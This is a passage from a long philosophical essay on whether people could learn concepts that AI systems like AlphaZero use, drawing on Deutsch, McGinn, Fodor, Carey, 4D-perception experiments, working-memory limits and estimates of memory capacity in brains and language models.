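The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his "Chinese room", in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written instructions. A common reply is that the whole system of person, instructions and paper understands Chinese. Even if it does, the person still doesn't understand Chinese, and Deutsch's claim is about what people can understand. Deutsch likes to quote Einstein as saying, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." A participant in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* answers that the pencil helped because the important results went back into Einstein's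 head, where he could reason with them. The person doing the multiplications gets no comparable results to reason with.

So a brain's ability to run any program does not show that its owner can understand what the program does. Deutsch doesn't simply equate the two, and another participant in the discussion notes that he distinguishes universal computers from universal explainers. Deutsch also told Walker that a universal machine comes with almost nothing built in, and that it mainly lacks the knowledge needed to write the right program. Presumably he would say that the person in the example runs the model on paper, whereas someone whose own thinking worked like the program would understand whatever there was to understand.

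The hardware argument can't settle whether a person could learn to think like that, as Deutsch's remarks about apes show. He told Patel that one could in principle program an ape's brain with a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons. If so, an ape's hardware is good enough for quantum mechanics. Yet no ape can learn quantum mechanics, so McGinn would call apes closed to it. The difference between apes and people must then lie mainly in their software, and Deutsch needs a separate argument that people can learn every concept with the software they have.

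### Does explaining come in degrees?

Deutsch draws here on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising their guesses. Deutsch infers that all thinking beings must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way. An extraterrestrial might guess faster or better, but it would have no method that people lack.

Deutsch also expects any explainer with a fixed limit on its ideas to get stuck eventually. He told Walker that in 1900, nobody looking for new ways to generate electricity would have expected to find one in the uranium atom. A machine incapable of thinking about uranium would never have invented nuclear power.

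People have not got stuck so far, but that would also be true if their understanding had a limit they hadn't reached yet. Turing could prove that his machine was universal because he had defined exactly what the other machines could do. Nobody has similarly defined the full range of possible explanations, or proved that guessing and criticism would lead to all of them. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch writes that the attributes of a mind seem to have arrived in humans "in one jump to universality", and says he only tentatively assumes that none of them can exist without the others.

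Another possibility is that the ability to explain comes in degrees, and that humans have a lot of it but not all. Patel asked whether the 21 to 24 percent of Americans who scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey could understand quantum computing. People at that level can't do tasks such as totaling a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said they could, except for those with serious brain damage. He thinks the group is far too large for brain defects to explain the scores, and that its members lack knowledge instead. Some, he said, would have to learn a whole culture, including its logic and mathematics, before they could start on the physics. He compared them to relatives of his who had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

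Patel then cited research in which identical twins raised in different families had very similar IQ scores. Deutsch replied that a correlation is not an explanation and that parents might be responding to some trait nobody has thought to measure. They also discussed a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping onto the handle, and so seems to form a theory and test it. Deutsch attributed this to a sophisticated program in the cat's genes. He argued that animals cannot go beyond such programs. A dog caught in a bush, he said, can only shake itself, because it has no notion of making things temporarily worse to get free.

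These replies are consistent with one another, but they make the claim very hard to test. If someone fails to learn something, Deutsch can always say that they lacked the background knowledge or didn't want to learn it enough. When Patel asked what could falsify the view that all interesting problems are solvable, Deutsch said it was a philosophical theory that no experiment could prove wrong. Still, differences between people don't show that there is a limit to what people can understand, because two people may learn at very different speeds even if both could eventually learn anything.

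It is also unclear how far the claim applies to chess programs. Deutsch doesn't think that today's AI systems explain anything, and he told Naval, in *The Deutsch Files I*, that ChatGPT hadn't fundamentally changed his view of AI. Concept 23 might therefore be a pattern that a program uses but no mind has explained. If the pattern wins games for a reason, Deutsch would presumably expect people to be able to find that reason. He told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". But a huge, irregular pattern that happens to work might not be worth understanding in his sense, and his argument gives no reason to think that people could learn it.

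### Would an augmented learner still have a human mind?

If a device of the kind Deutsch describes gave someone a concept they could not have formed before, McGinn could accept this without giving up his view. Closure is relative to a type of mind, and a device that added a new way of forming concepts would have changed the type. Similarly, a monkey given a human brain might learn physics, but this wouldn't show that ordinary monkeys can.

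A participant in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* imagines adding hardware to a brain so gradually that the owner comes to regard the new parts as their own mind. The participant accepts that this future self could understand anything, but doubts that it could come back and explain what it knew to the present self. For instance, a kindergartner could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic but would have no idea why anyone was doing it.

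The example of the child also supports Deutsch's view, because children grow up to understand such things and we don't usually say that another kind of mind has replaced them. Deutsch points out that people have used technology to help them think ever since they invented writing and tallying. If people extended their minds in small steps, it would be hard to say at which step those minds stopped being human. But much of the technology for this doesn't exist yet, so a grandmaster who wants to learn concept 23 today has to use an ordinary brain and current tools.

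### Bare brains and scaffolded brains

A more modest optimism relies on tools that people already use. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, complain that pessimists such as McGinn and Chomsky consider only a brain working alone, without tools. Scientists extend their brains with writing, mathematics, instruments, computers and other people. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, but a detector can turn it into something visible. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the Higgs boson's discovery, but the physicists understand it collectively.

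Mathematics is especially useful because it lets people work with things they can't picture, such as a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. We can label the four corners of a square 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the eight corners of a cube with strings of three binary digits. Labelling a tesseract's corners the same way takes four digits, so it has 2^4 = 16 corners. An edge joins any two corners whose labels differ in one digit, so four edges meet at each corner. Since every edge has two ends, there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges.

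Intuition can also improve. Beginners in quantum mechanics have to trust the mathematics, but experts can often sense that a result is wrong before doing the full calculation. Boudry and colleagues think analogies help, partly because people can build one on another. Newton explained the orbit of a planet by comparing it to a cannonball fired from a mountain, and Ernest Rutherford later explained the atom by comparing it to planets orbiting the sun.

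Boudry and colleagues distinguish hard limits, where progress stops altogether, from soft limits, where each advance takes more effort than the last but further progress is always possible. If human knowledge has limits, they expect those limits to be soft.

They illustrate the danger of predicting hard limits on human understanding with a story about extraterrestrial anthropologists who visited the Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors noticed that human brains had evolved to deal with slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and concluded that people would never understand curved space-time. Human biology has not changed much since then, but physicists now understand curved space-time very well. The story is a good reason not to infer the limits of human learning from the brain alone. It is weaker evidence that people can learn everything, because we can only tell such stories about concepts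 that people eventually acquired.

Boudry and colleagues rely mainly on people's ability to combine their tools in an open-ended way. Even 20 tools allow more than a million combinations, and people keep inventing new tools. But endless combinations don't guarantee that one of them will work. Someone can add even numbers forever without reaching an odd number. A Humean mind with a notebook could likewise record and rearrange its observations of gases forever without forming the concept of a molecule. To escape such a limit, people need a tool that lets them form new kinds of ideas. Mathematics seems to have been one, since it gave physicists the wave function, which is unlike anything they had perceived.

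### Who has to prove what?

Boudry and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof is on the pessimists. They extend Vlerick and Boudry's demand about future science to tools, arguing that for every supposed mystery, a pessimist should show that no possible combination of tools would bring people any closer to a solution. They add that to make his case, McGinn would have to know what consciousness is, how the human mind works and why the two don't match, which is more than his own theory allows him to know.

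The demand is reasonable as a reply to McGinn, who claims that people will never solve the problem. Mathematicians have produced proofs of this kind. For example, they proved that nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. They didn't have to try every construction, because they showed that these tools can produce only lengths that people could calculate with arithmetic and square roots. Dividing a 60-degree angle into three equal parts requires a solution of 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0, which the tools can't produce. A pessimist would have to find a similar limitation that all mind extensions share. McGinn's conjecture that people understand things only by breaking them into parts is one attempt, but it is speculative.

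Nobody knows what tools people will invent, so pessimists cannot currently show that no tool would bring people "any closer" to a concept, even if some concepts really are closed. Their failure to show this is poor evidence that no concepts are closed. The demand is also too strict, because a light meter brings a blind man closer to the colour red but not to the experience of it.

Optimists who claim that people can understand everything need a proof as much as those who claim that people can't. Deutsch makes a claim of this kind. Boudry and colleagues say only that it is premature to predict that inquiry will come to an abrupt end or that some theories will never be fully comprehended, and they admit that both might happen. Rees hardly needs a proof, since he says only that *maybe* some aspects of reality are beyond us.

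Someone also has to understand what the tools produce. An ultraviolet camera helps because people can look at the picture. Rees imagines a "hypercomputer" that solves the equations of quantum mechanics for every atom in a breaking wave. Its results would be correct, but they wouldn't give people the insight they get from concepts such as viscosity and turbulence, which someone would still have to come up with.

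Boudry and colleagues might reply, as Dennett does, that it is mere prejudice to think only individuals can understand things. That is plausible for the Higgs boson, where each part of the work had someone who understood it and could explain it to colleagues. It is less plausible if a machine does one of the parts and nobody knows how. A team of a grandmaster and AlphaZero would play superb chess, but the grandmaster might still not understand concept 23.

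## Can learning give a mind a concept that it could not express before?

To understand concept 23, the grandmaster has to learn it rather than leave it to AlphaZero. Optimists assume that good enough training would make this possible. But Fodor argued that people can learn a concept only if their minds could already express it, and that training therefore never extends the range of what they can think.

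### Fodor's argument

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor proposed that people think in an inner language whose words are concepts. His argument about learning new ones runs roughly as follows:

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about what falls under it and test that hypothesis against examples.
2. The learner has to state the hypothesis in concepts they already have.
3. The correct hypothesis has the same content as the concept they are trying to learn.
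4. So a learner who can state the correct hypothesis can already express the concept.
5. So learning never adds to what a mind can express.

Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, illustrate this with a typical laboratory task. An experimenter shows people various objects and calls some of them "daxes". A dax is anything small or red, and people have to work this out from the examples. They can do so only if they already have the concepts SMALL, RED and OR. They can use the examples to find out which of their hypotheses is right, but not to gain a hypothesis they couldn't already frame. Rule and Piantadosi add that the same is true of neural networks, since a network's design determines which settings of its weights are possible and training only selects among them.

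If Fodor was right, people are born with a stock of basic concepts and can never grasp a concept they can't build from that stock, however well they are taught. This would be cognitive closure in McGinn's sense, and we would have a clear account of the concept-forming procedure that causes it.

However, the argument doesn't show how much the original stock of concepts can express. A limit fixed at birth might still allow a person to express everything a chess program computes. Fodor's conclusion also covers only learning. He accepted that people might gain concepts in other ways, such as brain maturation, surgery or a blow to the head.

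An obvious reply is that people learn complex concepts by combining simple ones. Cain, in *50,000 Innate Concepts*, gives the example of BACHELOR, which a learner could define as an unmarried man. Fodor answered in 1981 that very few concepts work like this. Philosophers and linguists had long tried to define ordinary words in simpler terms, and he thought they had nearly always failed. He therefore treated most single-word concepts, including CARBURETOR, as innate and primitive, meaning not made of other concepts.

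In *LOT 2* (2008), Fodor went further and argued that people cannot learn even complex concepts. To test whether some word means "green or triangular", he said, a learner must already be able to think of things as green or triangular. He suggested that people acquire concepts without learning them. They first learn what a typical example is like, and then the brain "locks" onto the property the concept refers to, through a process that involves no reasoning.

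Laurence and Margolis (2002) observe in *Radical Concept Nativism* that few people have accepted Fodor's conclusion, but that it has been hard to say what is wrong with his argument. One weak point is its claim that all learning is hypothesis testing. People also learn by memorising and by being told things, and a learner can start using a word before knowing what it means.

### How children learn to count

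In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, a summary of her 2009 book, the psychologist Carey (2011) argues that children can acquire concepts they could not express before by using words that do not yet have a full meaning for them. She calls this process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Her main example is how children learn to count.

Infants can keep track of up to three or four individual objects. They can also estimate larger quantities, though too roughly to tell 10 things from 11. As children learn to talk, they pick up grammatical distinctions such as singular and plural, but none of these abilities lets them represent exactly ten.

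American middle-class children learn to recite the number words shortly after their second birthday. They can point at objects while counting, but they don't know what counting is for. They first learn what "one" means and take every other number word to mean something like "some". About seven to nine months later they learn "two", and then "three" and "four". At around three and a half, they work out how counting gives the size of any set they can count.

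Carey cites children's consistency across very different tasks as evidence that this last step is a real change. A child who understands only "one" and "two" can't hand over five toys on request or say how many there are when someone adds one toy to a group of five. Children who succeed at one of these tasks succeed at the others.

The memorised word list serves as a placeholder. At first, "one, two, three, four" means no more to a child than "a, b, c, d", but the words always come in the same order. Children then connect the first few words to sets they can already keep track of. For example, they store a mental model of a pair and apply "two" to any set that matches it one to one. Eventually they notice that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one object to the set. From these few cases, they conclude that the same holds for every word on the list, including those for sets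 too large to take in at a glance.

Carey thinks scientists do something similar. The astronomer Johannes Kepler coined the term *vis motrix* for whatever in the sun moved the planets, long before anyone could say what it was. Analogies with light and magnetism helped him fill in the details, and the idea became an ancestor of Newton's concept of gravity. A grandmaster could likewise use "concept 23" as a placeholder while studying examples.

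*Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations* (Carey, 2008) describes learning to count as only the first of several such episodes on the way to the concept of natural number. Fractions require another, and Carey reports that half of the college-bound American students who take the SAT don't understand them. This can hardly be because human minds are closed to fractions.

### Where does the rule come from?

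The psychologist Lance Rips and colleagues objected that Carey's account doesn't explain the leap. A child has seen that each of the first few number words stands for one more object than the word before. The same pattern fits a counting system that eventually starts again, as the hours do after twelve o'clock. Something in the child must favour the rule that keeps going, and the analogy between words and sets doesn't explain what that is.

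Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman gave a possible answer in 2012 with a computer model of a child learning number words. *The compositional nature of number concepts* compares the model's inner language to a programming language, with basic operations from arithmetic, logic and lambda calculus, a mathematical notation for functions. The model can recognise very small sets, remove an object from a set and find the next number word in the counting list. It searches for rules that fit the number words in its input, favouring short ones.

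With little data, the model learns a rule that covers only "one". It later adds "two" and "three" as separate cases, much as children do. With more data, it switches to a rule that refers to itself: if there is one object, say "one"; otherwise, set an object aside, count the rest and say the next word. For three objects, the rule sets two aside, gives "one" for the last, and then moves along the list to "two" and "three". This rule is simpler than a growing list of separate cases. A rule that started again after some number would need an extra condition, so the model would adopt it only if the data required it.

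The model explains the leap, but it also supports Fodor. Its primitives could express the counting rule before it was given any number words, and learning only found the rule. Rule and Piantadosi report that the philosopher Georges Rey makes the same point about children. He accepts that bootstrapping increases what children can do with their concepts, but not what their minds could in principle express.

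Sudden improvements also do not show that a mind has gained expressive power. *The Enigma of Number* (Ramscar, Dye and colleagues, 2011) used simulations to show that a single, gradually changing learning system can produce apparent jumps in performance. Carey's case is therefore stronger as an account of how people come to use new concepts than as a refutation of Fodor. The grandmaster, however, needs only to be able to use concept 23.

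### Two primitives are enough for any computation

Rule and Piantadosi accept that learning can't increase what a mind could express in principle, because they think human minds can already express everything computable. This doesn't require a huge stock of innate concepts. Combinatory logic, a system from the 1920s, has only two primitives, S and K, and is Turing-complete. Each primitive is an instruction for rearranging whatever follows it:

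- K x y becomes x.
- S x y z becomes x z (y z).

Neither looks anything like a concept, but we can use them to build OR, which people need to learn what a dax is. Let K stand for "yes" and SK for "no". If *p* is the answer to "Is it small?" and *q* is the answer to "Is it red?", then "small or red" is simply *p* K *q*:

- If *p* is yes, we have K K *q*, which becomes K, so the answer is yes.
- If *p* is no, we have S K K *q*, which becomes K *q* (K *q*) and then *q*, so the answer depends on whether the thing is red.

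OR can be written entirely in primitives as S(SKK)(KK). A mind with only S and K could therefore express OR from the start, but it would have to find this expression among many others. There are 42 ways to bracket six letters and 64 ways to fill the six positions with S or K, so there are 2,688 expressions of this length. For 20 letters, there are about 1.9 quadrillion. Checking a million of them per second would take almost 59 years.

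The question then is how long the search takes, and learning can shorten it. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine no more than five symbols at a time, so it couldn't form the six-symbol expression for OR. But if it first learned the combination SKK and named it I, it could write OR as S I (K K), which has only four symbols. So learning one concept can make another expressible for a mind with limited memory. Fodor knew about such limits, which every person has, but thought they were irrelevant to his argument, which concerned minds with unlimited resources.

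Rule and Piantadosi also propose that having a concept is a matter of degree. They measure how much of a concept c a learner has as T(c) − R(c), where T(c) is the number of bits of information needed to specify c and R(c) is the number the learner still has to get from elsewhere. They compare this to two word processors that can both express *The Hobbit*, whose text contains about 587,000 bits. An ordinary one needs someone to type in the whole book. The other has an unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters, so it already has nearly all of the book and needs only the correct order, which takes about 57 bits.

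On this measure, closure would mean that R(c) is infinite. Indigo buntings, for example, are migratory birds that learn which way is north from the night sky, but the mechanism they use to do this could not acquire the concept CARBURETOR from any amount of stargazing. R(c) can also be finite but larger than T(c), if a learner's existing ideas interfere. Rule and Piantadosi suggest this may be why people find relativity so hard.

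It is less certain that human minds are universal in the way this argument requires. Rule and Piantadosi point out that people can learn Turing-complete systems and reason about them. They think people can devise and analyse virtually any computation, not just follow rules mechanically. But analysing some programs is weak evidence that people could analyse all of them.

They also say that concepts are only some of the computations in a mind. Vision, for instance, involves many computations that the person seeing has no concept of. McGinn could therefore accept that the brain is universal and still deny that the part of the mind that forms concepts is universal.

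### Practising in four dimensions

Researchers have given people tasks in four-dimensional space to test whether training can take them beyond ordinary experience. *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020) reviews several of these experiments, including one from 2009 by Michael Ambinder and colleagues.

Ambinder's team used virtual reality to show four adults the four-dimensional equivalent of a tetrahedron. The participants saw a series of three-dimensional slices through it, as though they were walking along the fourth dimension. A flat creature could learn the shape of an apple similarly, by watching a series of two-dimensional slices. The participants then judged distances between corners, or angles, without feedback. Their answers tracked the true values, which accounted for 29 to 81 percent of the variation, depending on the person and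 the condition.

The task doesn't show how they did it. If two corners are 3 units apart in ordinary space and 4 units apart along the fourth dimension, the distance between them is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A participant could estimate the two parts separately and combine them, without picturing a four-dimensional object. The experimenters thought the participants were using visual images, but described these as primitive and short-lived. A follow-up study tested three adults' judgments of hypervolume, the four-dimensional equivalent of volume, because hypervolume can't be reduced to a length or an angle. They did better than chance, but researchers disagree about whether even this requires a four-dimensional representation.

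*Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (Aflalo and Graziano, 2008) reports a harder test. Five adults practised steering through four-dimensional mazes on their own computers. Each maze had three right-angled bends, one of them in the fourth dimension, whose two directions the experimenters called "hot" and "cold". At the end of each maze, the players pointed back to the start, and the program told them how far off they were. Random pointing would give an average error of 90 degrees. A player who handled three dimensions perfectly but ignored the fourth would average 28 degrees.

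Four of the five players beat that score, with average errors of 8 to 17 degrees in their last ten mazes. They had spent from about an hour and a half to five and a half hours on the four-dimensional mazes. One of them was stuck at about 46 degrees for more than 100 mazes, then suddenly improved. If the experiment had ended before then, this player would have seemed to have reached a limit. The fifth player averaged 28 degrees when they stopped after 164 mazes, and nobody knows whether they would have improved too.

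The maze results aren't entirely conclusive, because a player could in principle add up the distance travelled in each direction and calculate the answer. He, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces*, tried a task that depends more on perception. Five people wearing virtual reality headsets saw pairs of moving cubes or tesseracts and had to say which one was keeping its shape. When they could move their heads, they were right about 90 percent of the time for tesseracts and 97 percent for cubes. He and colleagues call this "3 1/2 D perception" because they have no evidence that anyone fully experienced a fourth dimension.

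These results don't refute Fodor, since people could already describe a fourth dimension as one more direction at right angles to the other three. They are stronger evidence against hasty claims of psychological closure, because a few hours of practice gave most of the maze players a skill that nothing in their ordinary lives had prepared them for.

But people can learn a new skill without gaining a new experience. Ogmen and colleagues mention experiments in which people wore glasses that turned everything upside down. With practice, the wearers could cycle through city streets, but in general the world never came to look the right way up.

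### Concepts that seem to require an experience

The only obstacle for McGinn's man born blind is that he has never seen color. He can learn that ripe tomatoes are red and that orange lies between red and yellow, but not what red looks like. The philosopher John Locke told of a studious blind man who announced that he finally understood scarlet and that it was like the sound of a trumpet.

Fodor's account suggests why study doesn't help. In his view, people acquire basic sensory concepts when the right kind of stimulation triggers them, not by testing hypotheses. Human biology determines which concepts are available and what triggers them. The blind man may therefore have the same inborn potential as anyone else but lack the trigger. A device that stimulated his brain in the right way might supply it, though a better description of red would not.

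The philosopher Frank Jackson made a similar point in 1982 with Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, but she seems to learn something when she first sees red. Some philosophers, including David Lewis, reply that she gains only new abilities, such as imagining red, and no new fact. But if concepts are abilities, she would still have gained part of a concept that no textbook could give her.

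Universal primitives don't solve this problem, because the blind man could calculate on paper what a sighted person's brain does and still not know what red looks like. Four-dimensional space is easier to teach because its geometry consists of relations that a computer can calculate and project onto a screen. The blind man could also learn the relations between colours, but he still wouldn't know what the colours look like.

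Concept 23 is more like the geometry. Whether a chess position contains the concept has a correct answer, and the grandmaster can see the whole board. The definition of a machine concept doesn't require the grandmaster to share an experience with AlphaZero, if AlphaZero has any. The grandmaster might still never learn the concept, but the example of the blind man gives no reason to expect this.

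## When is a concept learnable in principle but out of reach in practice?

Even if humans can learn concept 23 in principle, it might require more memory than the grandmaster has, or more study time than the grandmaster has left, which is perhaps 50 years. Psychologists have measured some of these limits, so we can estimate how large or complex a concept would have to be before nobody could learn it.

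### How much people can hold in mind

Working memory holds the information a person is using at the moment, such as a partial result when they add 79 and 86 in their head. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items at once. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that the real limit is three to five, with an average of about four.

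Much of the difference comes from grouping. Cowan counts chunks, which are sets of items strongly linked to each other in long-term memory. The twelve letters "fbicbsibmirs" become four chunks once someone notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. To find the underlying limit, experimenters have to stop people from grouping or rehearsing, for example by making them repeat a single word while they study a list. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that when Chen and Cowan prevented rehearsal, people recalled about three chunks regardless of the list's length, and regardless of whether each chunk was a single word or a pair of words they had already learned to associate.

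Cowan lists seven rival views, including one that memory is limited by time rather than by the number of items. Psychologists have not settled the matter, and the full title of *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* still includes the question of whether the number is four or seven, both of which are far below 40.

Understanding a concept also requires relating items to each other. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, describe someone whose choice of restaurant depends on how much money they have. The importance of the occasion may matter too, but mainly when they have plenty of money, and hunger may make them extravagant unless they are really poor. Each variable changes the effect of the others, so the person can't consider them one at a time. Halford and colleagues proposed that people can relate about four variables at once. This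 would explain why it is surprisingly hard to say what day tomorrow is if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday. (It is Wednesday.)

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues tested the proposal with graphs of statistical interactions, in which each variable's effect depends on the others. According to a press account, *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), the participants were 30 academics used to reading such data. They had to complete sentences describing interactions among two to five variables, which were fictitious so that nobody could rely on familiar groupings. Their speed and accuracy fell significantly between three variables and four, they did no better than chance with five, and one participant reported repeatedly losing information.

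The experiment measured what people can do with an unfamiliar problem, not what they could do after a year of practice. But it suggests one way lessons on concept 23 could go wrong. According to a University of Queensland press release (2005), overloaded workers may fall back on a simplified version of a task that leaves out some factors. A grandmaster might do the same and believe they had learned the whole concept.

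### What chunking can and cannot do

Practice can take people far past these limits. Chase and Ericsson (1979) read random digits to a man they called SF, at one digit per second, and asked him to repeat them in order. The number he could repeat rose from 7 to about 70 after slightly more than 200 hours of practice over 18 months.

SF, a long-distance runner, turned groups of three or four digits into running times. For example, he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He then arranged the groups into larger groups. Another participant invented a similar code using dates and times of day but never arranged her groups into larger ones, and she stopped improving at about 18 digits.

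SF's working memory had not grown. He almost never used groups of more than four digits, and after having trouble combining five groups, he kept to four groups at most. When Chase and Ericsson switched from digits to letters after three months of practice, his span fell back to about six consonants. Chunking let him use long-term memory to get round the limit, but only for the kind of material he had practised.

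Scientists use chunks to build up difficult concepts. Halford and colleagues give the example of velocity, which relates distance and time but which a driver can read as a single number. Physicists use velocity to define acceleration, and then acceleration and mass to define force, without relating more than four variables at once. But while they are using a chunk, they can't see the relations inside it. To work out how velocity changes when a journey is longer but takes less time, they have to unpack velocity into distance and time.

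This works only if the concept has parts that people can treat separately. Suppose John plays tennis at the school, and John and Mark both play soccer in the park. People can remember this as two lists, one of who plays which game and one of where each game is played. If Mark also starts playing soccer at the school, the two lists will wrongly imply that John does too, so people have to remember each combination of person, game and place instead.

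A network might use a relation among 40 variables that nobody can split up like this. But a concept isn't hard just because it involves many variables. To find out whether an odd number of 40 lights are on, a person only has to count them. The length of the instructions for applying a concept is a better guide to how hard it is to learn.

### Measuring a concept by its shortest description

The description length of a concept is the number of bits in its shortest complete description, where a bit is a single yes-or-no choice. One formal version is Kolmogorov complexity. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the length of the shortest program that makes a given computer produce a particular string. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter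 than the record itself.

People find categories with long descriptions harder to learn. In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied categories of objects with three yes/no features. There are eight such objects, and each category contained four of them. Apart from swapping or reversing features, there are only six types of category. Feldman, in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, worked out the shortest formula for each type using "and", "or" and "not", and counted how many times it mentioned a feature. The lengths matched the order of difficulty that Shepard and his colleagues had found:

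| Type | Example of a rule | Length of formula | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Dark | 1 | Easiest |
| II | Dark and large, or light and small | 4 | Second easiest |
| III, IV and V | Light, unless it is both large and round, in which case dark (type V) | 6 | About equal to each other |
| VI | An even number of the features dark, large and round | 10 | Hardest |

Feldman then tested 41 types of category, with three or four features, on 215 people. They saw drawings of amoebas, sorted into examples and non-examples of a species, for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified every drawing from memory. They made more mistakes when the formula was longer. Formula length and whether the examples were the smaller or the larger group together explained about half the variation in scores. More variation was unexplained with four features than with three, so we should be careful about extending the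 result to a chess concept that might involve dozens of features. However, Fass and Feldman (2002) found in *Categorization Under Complexity* that description length also accounted well for how people learned highly irregular categories.

The length of a description also depends on vocabulary. The formula for type VI mentions features ten times, but anyone who knows what an even number is can state the rule in a few words. A concept that takes pages to describe in today's chess terms might be short in terms nobody has invented yet. But new vocabulary is unlikely to help much if the concept has no pattern.

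### Categories without a pattern

The shortest description of a patternless category is the full list of answers, as with the 40 network units. For n yes/no features, that list has 2^n bits. At one bit per second, reading it takes 12 days for 20 features, 34 years for 30, and 35,000 years for 40.

Almost all possible categories are learnable in principle but out of reach in practice. A category can be written as a list of N bits that records whether each possible object belongs to it. There are 2^N such lists, but fewer than 2^(N − 10) descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter than the list. So fewer than one category in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. A category picked at random over 40 features would almost certainly be one that nobody could learn.

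But training doesn't pick concepts at random. A chess program that plays well in positions it has never met must have found some pattern, because in a patternless category the known cases give no clue to the others. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains a theorem by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant that makes this more precise. Suppose that a learner considers |H| hypotheses, one of which is correct, and chooses any that fits all the examples so far. The learner will probably do well on new cases from the same source after

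m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

examples, where ε is the error rate the learner will accept and δ is the chance of doing worse than that.

If each hypothesis can be described in 1,000 bits, there are at most 2^1000 of them. About 7,000 examples are then enough for a 99 percent chance of getting at least 90 percent of new cases right, even with 40 yes-or-no features and more than a trillion possible cases. If the learner instead considers every possible category over 20 such features, the same calculation gives about 7.3 million examples. Only about a million cases exist, so the learner would have to see nearly all of them.

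Language models also have to rely on patterns. Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. They found that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. They cite a real model of this size that was trained on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times as much. Models they trained on ordinary text memorised details until they ran out of capacity, then began to learn more general patterns.

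A system that generalises can't depend entirely on patternless concepts, but its patterns may still be too long for people to learn.

### Patterns too long for a lifetime

A category over 40 yes-or-no features might have a shortest description of 10 billion bits. That is less than a hundredth of the length of a full list of cases, so the category has plenty of pattern. According to Valiant's formula, a system could learn to classify at least 90 percent of new cases correctly from about 69 billion examples, or 6 percent of the possible cases. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with about 3 billion weights could store the description. A person reading one bit per second would need 317 years to finish it.

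A patternless category over 30 features probably wouldn't fit in a person's memory either, if a 1986 estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer is right. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer analysed experiments in which people studied text, pictures, music or nonsense syllables and were tested minutes or days later. Often, he could separate memory from guessing by comparing their scores with those of people who had never seen the material. He divided the amount remembered by the study time and got about two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, this adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits, about as many as the category would require.

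Estimates for models vary with the task and the training:

- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per weight in small models trained on random labels.
- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2 bits per weight for an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers add to a trained model.
- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work that found about 2 bits per weight for facts, and puts the overall range at 2 to 4.

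A model would therefore need between about 280 million and 1.25 billion weights to store a billion bits, Landauer's estimate for human memory. A model with a trillion weights could store roughly 800 to 3,600 times that much. This suggests that some patterns could fit in a large model but not in human memory.

The comparison is very rough, though. Landauer's estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, and the random-string experiments by Morris and colleagues used models with fewer than 7 million weights, so applying their result to a trillion weights is a large extrapolation. The two figures also measure different things. The title of Landauer's 1988 paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*, makes clear that his figure isn't a limit on what a brain could store. The figure also leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, and a grandmaster's feel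 for a position may be closer to a skill than to a list of facts. Merkle mentions much higher estimates based on the brain's 10^13 to 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons). If each synapse stored a few bits, a brain could hold more than a model with a trillion weights, but nobody knows how many synapses contribute to memory.

The speed of learning may therefore matter more than storage. At two bits per second, a person who never slept would take in about 63 million bits a year and need about 160 years to learn the 10-billion-bit category.

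A model's total capacity also covers everything else it has learned, whereas the grandmaster wants only concept 23. Any concept a network computes can be described in about as many bits as the network's weights, or fewer. If a chess network had 50 million weights of 16 bits each, a person could memorise all 800 million bits in about 13 years at Landauer's rate. They would still understand the concept no better than the person who works through a language model's multiplications by hand. On these figures, patterns too long to learn in a lifetime are a more serious worry for large language models than for a chess network of this size.

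Nobody has shown that any real model uses a concept whose shortest description is billions of bits long. Even if one does, people might be able to learn part of it. For example, if a short rule gave the right answer in 95 percent of game positions and the remaining bits covered only exceptions, a player who knew the rule would do well on most tests of the concept.

### Is an astronomical cost as good as impossible?

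Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, thinks philosophers focus too much on what is possible in principle and too little on the resources it requires. He compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book. These differ only in quantity, but by so much that he thinks we should treat the difference as one of kind.

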